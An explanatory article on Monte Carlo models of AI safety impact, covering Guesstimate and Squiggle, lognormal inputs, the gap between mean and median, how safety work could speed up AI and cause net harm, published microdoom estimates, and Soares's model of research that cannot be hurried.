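# Sensitivity and sign instability in Monte Carlo models of AI safety impact

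## How Monte Carlo models of AI safety impact work

Monte Carlo models of AI safety impact are computer simulations that estimate how much a piece of AI safety work lowers or raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent ruin of humanity's future. AI safety is the study of how to keep very capable AI systems from causing such outcomes. A Monte Carlo model draws a random value for each uncertain input from a distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this many thousands of times to produce a range of results. Most published examples come from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use their money and careers to do the most good, and from researchers in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

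Monte Carlo models of AI safety impact can help a foundation with a million dollars to give, or a graduate choosing a career, estimate whether another year of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, and by how much. Nobody can run the experiment, so modellers break the question into parts that people can at least guess at. They often count in microdooms, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe. Researcher productivity is the number of microdooms that one researcher removes by working for one year. A model that also counts harm needs two more quantities. Time lost is how many years sooner advanced AI arrives because of the work, and risk per year lost is the rise in the probability of catastrophe if advanced AI arrives one year sooner. Multiplying the two gives the harm in the same unit as the benefit. Informed people differ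 by a factor of ten or more on all three quantities.

### Ranges in place of single numbers

When factors are this uncertain, multiplying best guesses together hides most of what the estimator does not know. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) made this point in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* about the Drake equation, which multiplies several factors to estimate how many civilisations the galaxy should hold. They argued that people who use single numbers in such an equation implicitly assume certainty about parameters they know very little about. Suppose there are nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying their midpoints of 0.1 gives one in a billion, or 100 inhabited stars among 100 billion. If the factors are instead drawn at random, about half of all draws give fewer than nine such stars. The average is still 100, because a few draws with many high factors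 offset the rest.

Ozzie Gooen, who developed the two tools that most of these models use, objected to two habits in a passage that appears in FlowingData's *An uncertain spreadsheet for estimates* (2016). People either treat each unknown as an exact mean, or multiply all the worst cases together and then all the best cases. He called both "quite incorrect". That is a little strong for using means, since the product of the means of independent factors equals the mean of their product, and only the spread is lost. Multiplying extremes is worse. If three factors each span a hundredfold range, multiplying the ends gives a millionfold range. With the lognormal distributions described below, the true 90% interval spans about 2,900-fold, because all three factors are rarely at the same extreme at once.

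### Guesstimate and Squiggle

Guesstimate is a spreadsheet whose cells can hold ranges. Gooen (2015) announced its public beta in *Guesstimate* on 30 December 2015. When a user types "5 to 10" into a cell, the program turns the range into a probability distribution that formulas in other cells can use. To multiply X by Y, the program draws 5,000 values of each, multiplies them pair by pair, and treats the 5,000 products as the distribution of the answer (Guesstimate, *Frequently Asked Questions*). The user then reads off the mean, the median and several percentiles. Gooen planned to add sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each input matters to the result, at a later date (Boing Boing, 2015).

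In the comments on Gooen's announcement of *Guesstimate*, a reader posted a model, adapted from an earlier one, of how much a marginal AI safety researcher reduces extinction risk. Another reader complained that one of the launch examples, on the influence of a British politician, gave a suspiciously narrow range, and noticed that some of its inputs seemed to be single numbers rather than ranges. That complaint applies to every model of this kind, because the spread of the output reflects only the uncertainty that someone entered in the inputs.

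Squiggle is a small programming language that does similar work. Gooen described an early version in November 2020 in *Squiggle Overview (2020)*, published by the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit he had founded in 2019. He intended Squiggle for situations with very little data, where people estimate most or all of the variables by intuition. The early version used exact solutions where they existed and otherwise drew samples, assuming that the distributions were fully independent of one another. QURI later built Squiggle Hub, a website for publishing models. One possible use described in *Announcing Squiggle Hub* was a function giving one person's estimates of the value of technical AI alignment, AI policy and biosafety over the next ten years.

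Neither tool is under active development now. Gooen announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (2026) that he was leaving for a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind. QURI has money for at least four years of basic upkeep, so both sites remain online.

### Lognormal inputs, medians and means

A range such as "1 to 100" defines a distribution only once somebody chooses its shape. Guesstimate's *Input Types* describes three options. In a uniform distribution, 1 and 100 are hard limits, every value between them is equally likely, and the mean is 50.5. In a normal distribution, they are the 5th and 95th percentiles, the mean is still 50.5, and nearly 5% of draws fall below zero. In a lognormal distribution, they are also the 5th and 95th percentiles, but every draw is positive, the median is 10 and the mean is 26.6. In Squiggle, typing "1 to 100" gives the lognormal. According to Squiggle's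 documentation, the developers added this shorthand because people commonly use lognormals in practice.

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution. The lognormal suits a positive quantity that an estimator knows only to within some factor, such as when the best guess is 10 and the estimator considers 1 and 100 about equally far off. Vivarium Research's *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty*, a guide for people who build health simulations, recommends it for positive, unbounded quantities whose central value lies near the geometric mean of the two ends of the estimated range. There is also a mathematical reason to use it. Analytica's *Log-normal distribution* notes that the product of many independent positive variables tends towards a lognormal, whatever the shape of each variable's distribution. The lognormal fits probabilities less well because it has no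 upper limit, while probabilities cannot exceed 1. For such inputs, Guesstimate offers the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1.

For a lognormal whose 90% interval runs from *a* to *b*,

$$\text{median}=\sqrt{ab},\qquad \sigma=\frac{\ln(b/a)}{3.29},\qquad \text{mean}=\text{median}\times e^{\sigma^2/2}.$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The mean exceeds the median because the long right tail pulls it up, and the gap grows very fast as the range widens, since σ is squared inside an exponential. Multiplying independent lognormals widens the gap further. Their σ² values add, so the ratio of mean to median for the product is the product of the separate ratios.

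| Upper end divided by lower end | Mean ÷ median, one factor | Mean ÷ median, product of three such factors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 745 |
| 10,000 | 50 | about 128,000 |

Three factors with hundredfold ranges are not unusual in a model of AI risk. Their product has a mean 19 times its median, and 89% of draws fall below that mean. The median is more useful for judging what will probably happen, but anyone maximising expected value, as effective altruists generally try to do, has to use the mean, which depends heavily on a minority of extreme draws.

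### How safety work could do harm

Safety techniques can bring advanced AI sooner by making current systems easier to sell. For example, teaching a customer-service system to follow instructions instead of insulting callers makes it safer in one sense, but also makes it marketable, which gives its owner revenue to train a more capable successor. The same work can also raise the risk without speeding anything up, by making a company more willing to release a dangerous system. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of releasing a system, and a released system has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 6%. If safety research cuts the 30% to 10%, but makes the system behave so well in tests that the chance of release rises to 80%, the total risk rises to 8%. How plausible this is depends on whether failures come gradually, with small accidents as a warning, or only once a system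 is powerful enough for the failure to be fatal.

Safety advocates may also draw talent and money to AI. Some people who hear them argue that AI will be the most powerful technology in history will decide to build it or invest in it. Training programmes for safety researchers teach skills that companies also hire for other purposes. Some people who distrust the existing laboratories start a competing one, which can shorten every laboratory's schedule.

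A project can also do harm by crowding out better work. Good researchers, grants and senior attention are scarce, so a weak project that hires someone away from a strong one can leave the world worse off even if it removes some risk itself. The modeller deducts this loss from researcher productivity and doesn't need to change the arrival date of AI. Sales, recruitment and new laboratories instead enter a model mostly through time lost before AI arrives, which the modeller multiplies by the risk per year lost.

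### Subtraction and the sign of the answer

Many impact models simply multiply the number of researchers by the risk each removes and the value of the future they protect. If every factor is positive, the result is positive in every draw, however wide the ranges. Squiggle's "to" shorthand almost guarantees this because it does not accept values of zero or less, according to Squiggle's *Dist* reference page. Such a model can misestimate the work's benefit by a factor of a million and still be unable to show that the work is harmful. To allow a negative result, the modeller has to include harm explicitly, normally as a term to subtract.

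A model that does so can be as short as this, in Squiggle, with arbitrary ranges in microdooms:

```
benefit = 1 to 100
harm = 0.3 to 100
benefit - harm
```

The median benefit is 10 microdooms and the median harm is 5.5, and benefit exceeds harm in about 61% of draws. The means are much closer, at 26.6 and 26.0, because the harm has a wider range and therefore a heavier tail. The expected net effect is a gain of only 0.6 microdooms, which a 3% error in either mean could reverse. Models that compare the researchers a programme adds with the time it takes up have the same form, with one product of several factors subtracted from another.

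Sign instability means that a model's net result switches between good and bad when the model is rerun, when its inputs change within plausible ranges, or when its structure changes in plausible ways. These causes need separate treatment because only instability across reruns is easy to fix.

**Too few samples** can make the estimate switch between a small gain and a small loss each time the page is reloaded. With 5,000 draws, the standard error of the net mean in the three-line model is about 1.9 microdooms, three times the mean of 0.6. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so reducing it to 0.3 would take about 210,000 draws. For lognormals, a formula gives the means without sampling.

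**Disputed inputs.** Two people may accept the same three lines but disagree about the ranges. Raising the top of the harm range from 100 to 103 turns the expected effect negative. Raising it to 300, a modest disagreement by the standards of this subject, gives an expected loss of 59 microdooms, even though benefit still exceeds harm in 51% of draws. An input's break-even value is the value at which the expected effect changes sign with the other inputs held fixed, which here is about 102. Running more draws doesn't settle the disagreement, because it only gives a more precise estimate of what one person's guesses imply.

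The result also depends less on the estimator's judgment than it appears to. In the original version, more than half of the average harm comes from the 5% of draws above 100, which fall outside the range the estimator gave. The estimator gave only two numbers, so the tail that determines the model's conclusion comes from the lognormal formula.

Structural uncertainty is doubt about which quantities belong in a model and how they combine, rather than about their values. One modeller leaves out the harm term and gets a positive answer every time. Another halves the harm, reasoning that someone else would probably have caused the same speed-up anyway, and the expected gain rises from 0.6 to 13.6 microdooms. A third adds background risk, the yearly chance of existential catastrophe from causes other than advanced AI. If advanced AI would end some of those dangers, its earlier arrival does some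 good as well as harm.

Treating the inputs as independent is also a structural choice, but it is easy to miss because it can be the software's default. If the three factors in the table that each have a hundredfold range were perfectly correlated, the mean of their product would be about 6,800 times its median instead of 19 times. Perfect correlation is too strong an assumption, but some correlation is likely, because a person who expects a high risk from AI will tend to give pessimistic answers to several questions.

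Limited evidence on how much freedom a modeller has comes from *Introducing Squiggle AI* (Gooen, 2025), which describes a tool that used a language model, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write Squiggle models on request. Gooen reported that the tool's estimates were often highly overconfident and left out important considerations, and that different runs often reached very different results. He advised users to generate two to four versions of each model. These differences do not isolate structural uncertainty, because the runs varied in their inputs as well as their structure, and a language model from 2024 is a poor stand-in for a careful human modeller. They still suggest that the wording of a question leaves most modelling choices open.

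Ranking reversal is a milder problem that people can mistake for sign instability. It is a change in which of two options comes out ahead when neither is harmful. For example, safety research, using the benefit line above, has a higher mean than a rival project worth "5 to 50" in the same unit (26.6 against 20.2) but a lower median (10 against 15.8). A funder who picks the wrong one still does some good. If the sign is in doubt, the funder may be paying to make a catastrophe more likely, in which case funding nothing would be better.

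## Researchers gained against time lost: a worked model

A model with two terms is enough to weigh the researchers that a programme adds against the time that it costs:

$$\text{net risk removed}=N\times p-T\times r$$

N is the number of researcher-years added, p is researcher productivity, T is time lost and r is risk per year lost. Suppose a training programme brings 500 people into safety research for ten years each, adding 5,000 researcher-years. The programme also makes advanced AI arrive a little sooner, through the sales and recruitment described earlier. The ranges below are illustrative and don't come from a published model, and the results are an original calculation. Each uncertain input has an independent lognormal distribution.

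| Quantity | 90% interval | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years added | fixed | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Researcher productivity (microdooms) | 0.3 to 3 | 0.95 | 1.21 |
| Time lost (years) | 0.1 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Risk per year lost | 0.1% to 10% | 1% | 2.66% |
| Benefit (percentage points) | 0.15 to 1.5 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Harm (percentage points) | 0.02 to 4.2 | 0.32 | 1.08 |

In Squiggle the whole model takes four lines:

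```
benefit = 5000 * (0.3 to 3) / 1000000
timeLost = 0.1 to 1
riskPerYearLost = 0.001 to 0.1
benefit - timeLost * riskPerYearLost
```

One percentage point is 10,000 microdooms, so the median benefit of about 4,740 microdooms is 0.47 points. The median harm is 0.32 years times 1%, or 0.32 points. The ratio of benefit to harm is lognormal, with a median of 1.5 and a σ of 1.71, and benefit exceeds harm in about 59% of draws. But mean harm is 1.08 points and mean benefit is only 0.61, so the programme raises the risk of catastrophe by 0.47 points in expectation.

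### Why the median and the mean disagree

The harm is the product of two uncertain factors, time lost and risk per year lost, and the second spans a hundredfold range. The harm's σ² is 2.45 (0.49 from time lost plus 1.96 from risk per year lost), so its mean is 3.4 times its median. The benefit has a single uncertain factor with a tenfold range, and its mean is only 1.3 times its median. The programme removes a little risk in a typical draw, but in a minority of draws it adds several points, and those draws outweigh the rest. The worst 5% of draws for harm account for 47% of the average harm.

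As with the three-line model earlier, part of that tail goes beyond what the estimator stated. Draws above 10% account for about 40% of the mean risk per year lost, and about one draw in 2,000 exceeds 100%. Capping those impossible draws at 100% lowers the mean harm by only about 1%. Discarding all draws above 10% brings the expected effect to −0.07 points, still a loss, but a very small one.

Sampling noise doesn't explain the negative result. With Guesstimate's 5,000 draws, the standard error of the net mean is about 0.05 points, so rerunning the model would almost never turn the mean loss of 0.47 points into a gain.

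A 41% chance of net harm is also less alarming than it sounds. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, guessed in a 2021 online Q&A that about half of all well-intentioned actions make the world worse in hindsight (Christiano, in *AMA*). The size of the losses, rather than their frequency, counts against the programme here.

### Changing the inputs

Dividing the risk per year lost by ten, to between 0.01% and 1%, turns the expected loss into a gain of about 0.50 points. Multiplying productivity by ten instead, to between 3 and 30 microdooms, gives an expected gain of about 4.98 points. Benefit exceeds harm in 94% of draws in both cases, because both changes multiply the ratio of benefit to harm by ten. The expected gain is ten times as large in the second case because the programme's benefit and harm are both ten times as large as in the first.

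The careers organisation 80,000 Hours collected expert views in *Anonymous advice* on whether people worried about AI should take jobs that advance it. One expert thought that effective altruists generally worry too much about speeding up capabilities. Someone who agrees might well choose the lower range for risk per year lost, and would then approve a programme that they would reject using the original ranges.

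Widening a range can also change the sign, even if the best guess gets worse. If an estimator becomes less sure about productivity and replaces "0.3 to 3" with "0.01 to 30", the median falls from 0.95 to 0.55 microdooms, and benefit exceeds harm in only 48% of draws. But the mean rises from 1.2 to 10.6 microdooms, and the expected effect becomes a gain of 4.2 points. The sign changes because the benefit now has a longer tail than the harm, even though the estimator has learned nothing in favour of the programme.

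### The exchange rate between researchers and years

Setting the net effect to zero gives the break-even condition as an exchange rate, the number of researcher-years needed to offset one lost year:

$$\frac{N}{T}=\frac{r}{p}$$

At the medians, a lost year adds 10,000 microdooms and a researcher-year removes 0.95, so it takes about 10,500 researcher-years to make up for one lost year. The programme supplies enough if time lost is at its median, about 15,800 researcher-years per lost year. At the means, it takes about 22,000 researcher-years to make up for a lost year, and the programme supplies far too few if time lost is at its mean, about 12,400.

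The second rate, the mean of r divided by the mean of p, is the right one for expected value. Averaging r/p over all draws instead gives about 35,900. That figure is too high because the averaging gives extra weight to draws with low productivity, while the expected benefit depends only on average productivity.

By the same condition, the programme breaks even on average if it adds 8,900 researcher-years instead of 5,000, if mean productivity is 2.15 microdooms instead of 1.21, if the mean time lost is 12 weeks instead of 21, or if the mean risk per year lost is 1.5% instead of 2.66%. Each change is by a factor of about 1.8, and informed people disagree by much more than that about the last three inputs.

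### Published estimates of researcher productivity

The best-known estimates come from Nikola Jurkovic's *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* (2023), which made three calculations of how much risk one more person removes. Jurkovic called them "extremely naive and simple" and assumed that existential risk from AI is above 20%.

His linear calculation assumes that growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, or 100,000 microdooms, with everyone contributing equally. Dividing that by the 9,650 added people gives about 10 microdooms each.

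For **diminishing returns**, he assumed that a field of 100,000 people would remove 20 points of risk and that the reduction grows with the logarithm of the field's size. The curve

$$R(n)=20\%\times\frac{\ln(1+n)}{\ln(100{,}001)}$$

reproduces his result of 49 microdooms for the next person to join a field of 350. It also implies that those 350 people have already removed about 10 points, half of everything that 100,000 could achieve. That is a great deal to credit to a small field in 2023.

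The third calculation assumes that researchers contribute unequally. Jurkovic assumed that the existing 350 people remove 10 points between them and that a tenth of them do 90% of the good. The mean is then 286 microdooms (100,000 divided by 350), while the median researcher removes 31 and even the researcher at the 90th percentile removes only 269. This mean covers people already in the field, so it is a poor guide to the impact of the next recruit, who joins after others have taken up the most obvious problems.

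In all three cases, Jurkovic assumes a total risk reduction of 10 or 20 percentage points and divides it by a few hundred or a few thousand people. The assumed total is large enough that every case gives at least one microdoom removed per safety researcher.

A later post, *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026), uses the same method with a wider range of assumptions. Its low case gives the whole field a 1% chance of cutting the risk by one percentage point, with 10,000 researchers working for 20 years. That comes to 0.0005 microdooms per researcher-year. Its middle case gives the field a 50% chance of cutting the risk by five percentage points, with 2,500 researchers working for five years. That comes to 2 microdooms per researcher-year, 4,000 times as much as in the low case.

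*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026), written by a first-year student choosing a career, starts from how fast research reduces risk. Hazem assumed that each doubling of all the safety research ever done cuts the remaining risk by 5%, the low end of a range suggested by a forum commenter. The new graduate supplies about 1.7 quality-adjusted researcher-years out of the field's 15,000, and Hazem assumed that nobody else would have done 30% of that work. With 90 billion people at stake and a cost of $4,000 per life saved, the career came out as equivalent to donating $13.6 million. That implies 3,400 lives saved, or 0.038 microdooms over a 3.6-year career, which is about 0.01 per year.

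That figure is based on a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe, which Hazem had attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group pointed out that its real estimate was 25%, and Hazem added a correction to the post. Since the result is proportional to this probability, the corrected value is 33 times higher, at about 0.35 microdooms per year.

Jurkovic counted whole careers, so the table below divides his figures by an assumed career length of ten years to make them comparable with the others. The last column keeps the original mean harm of 1.08 points and treats each published figure as the average productivity of the programme's 5,000 researcher-years.

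| Estimate | Microdooms per researcher-year | Benefit (points) | Net effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, low | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | −1.08 |
| Hazem, as published | 0.01 | 0.005 | −1.07 |
| Hazem, with 25% risk | 0.35 | 0.17 | −0.90 |
| Jurkovic, linear | 1.0 | 0.52 | −0.56 |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, middle | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.08 |
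| Jurkovic, unequal, median | 3.1 | 1.6 | +0.47 |
| Jurkovic, diminishing returns | 4.9 | 2.5 | +1.39 |
| Jurkovic, unequal, mean | 29 | 14 | +13.2 |

The sign changes between 2 and 3.1 microdooms, in the middle of the published range. It can also depend on the career length used to convert estimates to years. If a career in safety research lasts less than 4.8 years, perhaps because advanced AI arrives first, Jurkovic's linear estimate exceeds the break-even productivity and the programme becomes worthwhile on average.

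The table is poor evidence for widening the illustrative range of 0.3 to 3, even though its values are more spread out. Some of them are deliberate lower bounds, and none are measurements. A microdoom is also a change in total risk, so two people who agree on how far research reduces the risk in a given year can still disagree on microdooms if they disagree about how long the dangerous period will last.

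### The relative-share argument

Safety researchers often answer the worry about lost time by comparing their share of AI progress with their share of safety work. Christiano, who had recently left a job managing OpenAI's alignment team, argued that even if he tried full-time to push AI forward he would be "a small part of that effort", but that he was a much larger part of the work people would miss if AI arrived too soon. He thought that people who fear large accidental harms are usually making "a huge quantitative error", because it normally takes a lot of effort to change the world much. He made an exception for the case in which alignment work isn't really helping.

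The two-term model makes it possible to check how far this argument goes. Let *a* be the programme's share of all safety research done before advanced AI arrives, and *B* the risk that all this research removes. Let *b* be the programme's share of whatever is driving AI forward, and *Y* the number of years until advanced AI arrives. The benefit is then *aB*. The time lost is roughly *bY*, so the harm is *bYr*, and the programme does net good if

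$$\frac{a}{b}>\frac{Y\,r}{B}.$$

A large *a* and a small *b* are therefore enough only if *a*/*b* exceeds the harm of losing all the remaining years divided by the good that safety research does in those years.

Suppose advanced AI is ten years away and the field stays at the roughly 1,100 people that Hazem counts. The field then produces 11,000 researcher-years and the programme adds 5,000 more, so *a* is 31%. A mean time loss of 0.40 years out of ten makes *b* 4%. The programme's share of safety research is nearly eight times its share of AI progress, as the argument claims. But at the mean inputs the ratio has to be almost fourteen for the programme to do net good, so it does net harm. At the medians the ratio is 9.9 and needs to be only 6.6, so the programme does net good. Christiano's exception corresponds to a small *B*, which raises the ratio required.

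People also dispute the two shares. A reply to Christiano argued that if the safety community is right about how AI will develop, and most of the field is surprisingly wrong, the community's members may push AI forward as much as a far larger group would. In that case, a headcount understates *b*. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues that the safety research connected with effective altruism is small even compared with a single academic subfield, and that ordinary academic work overlaps with long-term safety. If so, *a* is smaller than it looks from inside the community. Critics of that post replied that a couple of the community's results from one year mattered more than the nine academic contributions the post listed from two decades.

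A smaller *a* reduces the programme's benefit only if returns diminish. If every researcher-year removes the same amount of risk, adding academics raises *B* by the same factor as it lowers *a*, and the programme's contribution stays the same. Under Jurkovic's logarithmic curve, the good done by one more researcher is close to a constant divided by the size of the field, so the programme's contribution is roughly proportional to *a*.

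The argument also assumes that the benefits of safety research come gradually. *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (Gooen and Shovelain, 2015) models a different case, in which a fixed amount of research remains before somebody can build a general AI, and another fixed amount before somebody can build a safe one. Whichever total is completed first decides the outcome. If the totals are 200 and 2,000 units, Gooen and Shovelain argued, a project is worthwhile only if it leaks less than 0.1 units of general AI research for each unit of safety research. In their example, a mathematics paper passes with a leakage of 0.09, and a simulation of a rat's brain fails with 0.17.

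The relative-share argument favors the rat simulation, but the project does harm whenever one more unit of safety research could decide the outcome. Suppose everyone else produces 3 units of safety research for every 97 units of general AI research. Leaking 0.17 units of general AI research then shortens the time available by only as long as the others take to produce 0.005 units of safety research, so the project leaves the world 0.995 units ahead. But at that pace the world completes about 6 of the 2,000 units it needs before general AI arrives, and one more unit would not change the outcome. An extra unit can decide the outcome only if the others are already close to finishing in time, which means that they produce about ten units of safety research for each unit of general AI research. The leak then loses 1.7 units of safety research, more than the one unit the project adds.

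Either Gooen and Shovelain's strict rule or Christiano's relaxed one can be right, depending on whether partial progress in safety has any value. In the two-term model it does, because each researcher-year removes some risk regardless of what anyone else achieves. This assumption favours the relative-share argument, but the argument still fails at the mean inputs.

If a lost year removed only the safety research that the existing field would have done in it, r would be 1,100 researcher-years times 1.21 microdooms, or about 0.13%. That is near the bottom of the illustrative range, and the programme would do far more good than harm. The loss is greater if the field is growing, because bringing AI forward removes the last and largest year of research. Hazem cites growth of about 21% a year for the technical side. If the whole field grew at that rate for ten years, its final year would contain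 about 7,400 researcher-years, and r would be about 0.9%. Expected harm exceeds expected benefit only if the mean of r is above 1.5%, so anyone who expects the programme to do more harm than good must think that a year brings something besides more researchers, such as time for governments to prepare or for research that must be done in sequence.

### Constant returns, independence and additivity

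The model multiplies researcher-years by a fixed productivity, so the five-hundredth recruit is worth as much as the first. Jurkovic's logarithmic curve can be used to estimate roughly how large the resulting error is. If 500 people joined a field of 350, constant returns at his figure of 49 microdooms each would remove 2.5 points of risk, while the curve gives 1.5. The field's starting size matters more. Readers of Jurkovic noted that the field was likely to grow, and if the same 500 people join a field of 1,100, the curve gives only 0.65 points. Since the mean harm is 1.08 points, the programme is worthwhile when the field has 350 people but harmful once it has grown to 1,100.

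The assumption that the inputs are independent affects the mean result only through the harm. People who expect a large loss of time may also expect each lost year to be more dangerous. If the logarithms of these two inputs have a correlation of 0.5, the mean harm rises from 1.08 to 1.76 points. With a correlation of −0.5, it falls to 0.66 and the programme almost breaks even. A correlation between productivity and risk per year lost does not change the mean result, because productivity affects only the benefit and risk per year lost affects only the harm. It changes only how often benefit exceeds harm, which rises from 59% to 61% of draws at a correlation of 0.5.

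The model adds the benefit and the harm, which assumes that neither affects the other. Earlier AI also cuts short the new researchers' own work, but losing 0.40 years of 500 people's research lowers the benefit by only about 0.02 points. The interaction could be larger if the research succeeds, because a method that reliably made AI safe would make later lost years almost harmless. The harm should therefore shrink in the draws with the highest productivity.

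Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, commented on Hazem's post that even worthless safety work does harm because it takes up attention. That would make some researchers' productivity negative, which a lognormal distribution doesn't allow. In the case with the lower risk per year lost, where the programme gains 0.50 points, the gain would disappear if about 41% of the researcher-years were as harmful as the rest are useful.

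The risk added by each lost year could also be negative. Christiano told the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2015 that faster AI progress might leave society less prepared, but that AI might also help with other existential risks. He said he was highly uncertain about the overall effect. If there is a 22% chance that a lost year lowers the risk by as much as it would otherwise raise it, the expected harm falls to 0.61 points and the programme breaks even.

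## Soares's model of research that cannot be hurried

Some research takes many years no matter how many people work on it, so adding researchers cannot make up for lost time. Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, built a toy model around this idea in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He was responding to researchers who admit that their work speeds up AI but defend it by saying it advances alignment more. Soares thought most such work does more harm than good.

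In Soares's model, aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year chunks, so 180 people could finish them in five years. He thought 1,800 people over ten years was more realistic, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 form four chunks that each take 25 consecutive years. Four people can work on these in parallel, but adding more people cannot shorten any of them.

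### A loss of two years

Suppose advanced AI is 26 years away. If everyone is competent, 36 people can each complete five short chunks while four others each complete one long chunk. All 40 finish with a year to spare.

Suppose a project brings AI two years closer and, in exchange, completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work. AI arrives after 24 years, when the four people on the long chunks each have a year left. Soares called the two-year loss "a death sentence". A thousand recruits would not help, because they would have to start the same chunks from the beginning and would finish even later.

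The conclusion depends on treating 24 years of work on a 25-year chunk as worthless. In the additive two-term model, each researcher-year removes some risk, so enough researchers can always make up for two lost years.

### From an exchange rate to a threshold

Let *A* be the number of years until advanced AI, *T* the time lost, *L* the length of the longest chunk, *n* the number of competent researchers and *W* the total work in person-years. The field finishes in time only if

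$$A-T\ge L\quad\text{and}\quad n\,(A-T)\ge W.$$

The second condition is slightly too lenient, because whole chunks have to fit into the time available. Adding researchers helps to meet the second condition but doesn't affect the first. With Soares's chunks, the number of researchers needed is as follows.

| Years until advanced AI | Researchers needed |
|---|---|
| 50 | 20 |
| 40 | 25 |
| 30 | 34 |
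| 26 | 40 |
| 25 | 40 |
| 24 | no number is enough |

If the field loses ten of its 50 years, it needs only five more researchers to compensate. It loses 200 researcher-years (20 people for ten years), which five people can make up over the remaining 40 years, so replacing each lost year takes 20 researcher-years. That number rises slowly as AI gets closer. Once fewer than 25 years remain, no number of additional researchers can make up for a lost year.

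The next table shows how many years the field can lose and still finish in time for different values of *L* and *A*, assuming it has enough people for the divisible work.

| Longest chunk | AI in 10 years | 15 years | 20 years | 26 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 25 |
| 10 years | 0 | 5 | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| 15 years | too late | 0 | 5 | 11 | 15 |
| 20 years | too late | too late | 0 | 6 | 10 |
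| 25 years | too late | too late | too late | 1 | 5 |
| 30 years | too late | too late | too late | too late | 0 |

A project that delays the research that cannot be hurried by two years is fatal where the table shows 0 or 1. Where the table shows a larger number, the project does good if the divisible work would otherwise go unfinished. Where it shows "too late", the project makes no difference. With a 25-year chunk, the same project is pointless if AI is 20 years away, disastrous if it is 26 years away, and may be worthwhile if it is 27 or more years away.

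Nobody knows *A* or *L* to within a year, and this uncertainty restores a kind of exchange rate. Suppose, for illustration, that AI arrives in "5 to 40" years and the longest chunk takes "5 to 50", with independent lognormal distributions. The longest chunk finishes in time in about 45% of draws. If AI arrives a year earlier, that falls to about 42%. If catastrophe follows if and only if the chunk is unfinished when AI arrives, losing that year adds about 3.2 percentage points of risk.

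That is about twice the worked model's break-even value of 1.5 points, which means long chunks of research are one way to justify the harm assumed in that model. The justification fails if finishing the longest chunk removes less than about half of the risk.

### Whether researchers stack

Soares made a broader claim in the title of a February 2023 post, *AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack*. Researchers stack if doubling a team roughly halves the time it needs. In the 2022 model, 90% of the labour stacks, although one commenter pointed out that even this divisible work takes at least five years. If alignment researchers generally don't stack, the long chunks make up much more of the work than Soares assumed in 2022.

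Soares's evidence in 2022 came from the history of mathematics and physics. He found it hard to imagine general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without somebody withdrawing for several years to rework the basic concepts. He thought that technical fields often develop around slightly wrong concepts, until a younger generation learns the techniques and finds a new way to look at the problem. If alignment needs three such rounds, a huge field working for five years will probably fail. He considered even 25 years fast for this kind of progress.

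Soares placed the study of existing systems' behaviour near the divisible end, because many people can make observations at once. He placed research that needs a theory of minds, or the right concepts for thinking about them, near the other end.

A commenter on Soares's note objected that all of his examples came from mathematics or theory, which is unusually hard to divide among researchers, whereas engineering has sped up greatly in wartime. Someone replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, since nobody knows how to do it even in principle, but that large numbers of engineers could help once a framework exists. On this view, the long chunks of work are mostly spent finding the framework.

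Another commenter doubted that a complete theory was necessary. People might develop a craft that works for current AI systems, then use those systems to help align slightly more capable ones. This approach does not require a 25-year chunk of research, but each improvement in alignment has to come before the next increase in capability. The commenter expected AI to improve slowly enough for this to work, and suggested that people might have to agree not to build systems more capable than they could align.

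Researchers who can't speed up each other's work can still be worth recruiting if they pursue different ideas. If each recruit has an independent 0.1% chance of finding an approach that works, 500 recruits have a 39% chance of finding at least one. But if a successful approach takes 25 years to develop, recruiting them doesn't improve the odds when only 24 years are left.

Even with AI 24 years away, the people on the long chunks in Soares's example would finish in time if they worked about 4% faster. Brendan Long, answering a request for ideas in *how to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, suggested relieving researchers of chores such as cooking and mowing the lawn, and giving them experts to question so that they learn new subjects faster. These measures could plausibly speed up researchers by a few percent without dividing the work. That would be enough in this example only because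 the loss of two years leaves the field just one year short.

### Limits on parallel research in AI

Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, examines a similar limit in AI development in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He contrasts producing goods with producing ideas: two identical factories make twice as many robots as one, but two teams that write the same paper add almost nothing to what one would have found. Extra researchers therefore speed up progress only if people can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. Standard growth models include diminishing returns, but in them enough researchers could still make technology advance arbitrarily fast.

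Trammell adds a limit he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let researchers divide, coordinate and combine their work. Effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and equipment or the ability to use them at the same time. This limit can rise, for example if a factory that has to test improvements one after another gets a simulator accurate enough to test many at once. Soares's model treats the 25 years as fixed, while Trammell's argument suggests that better tools could let people do more of the work in parallel.

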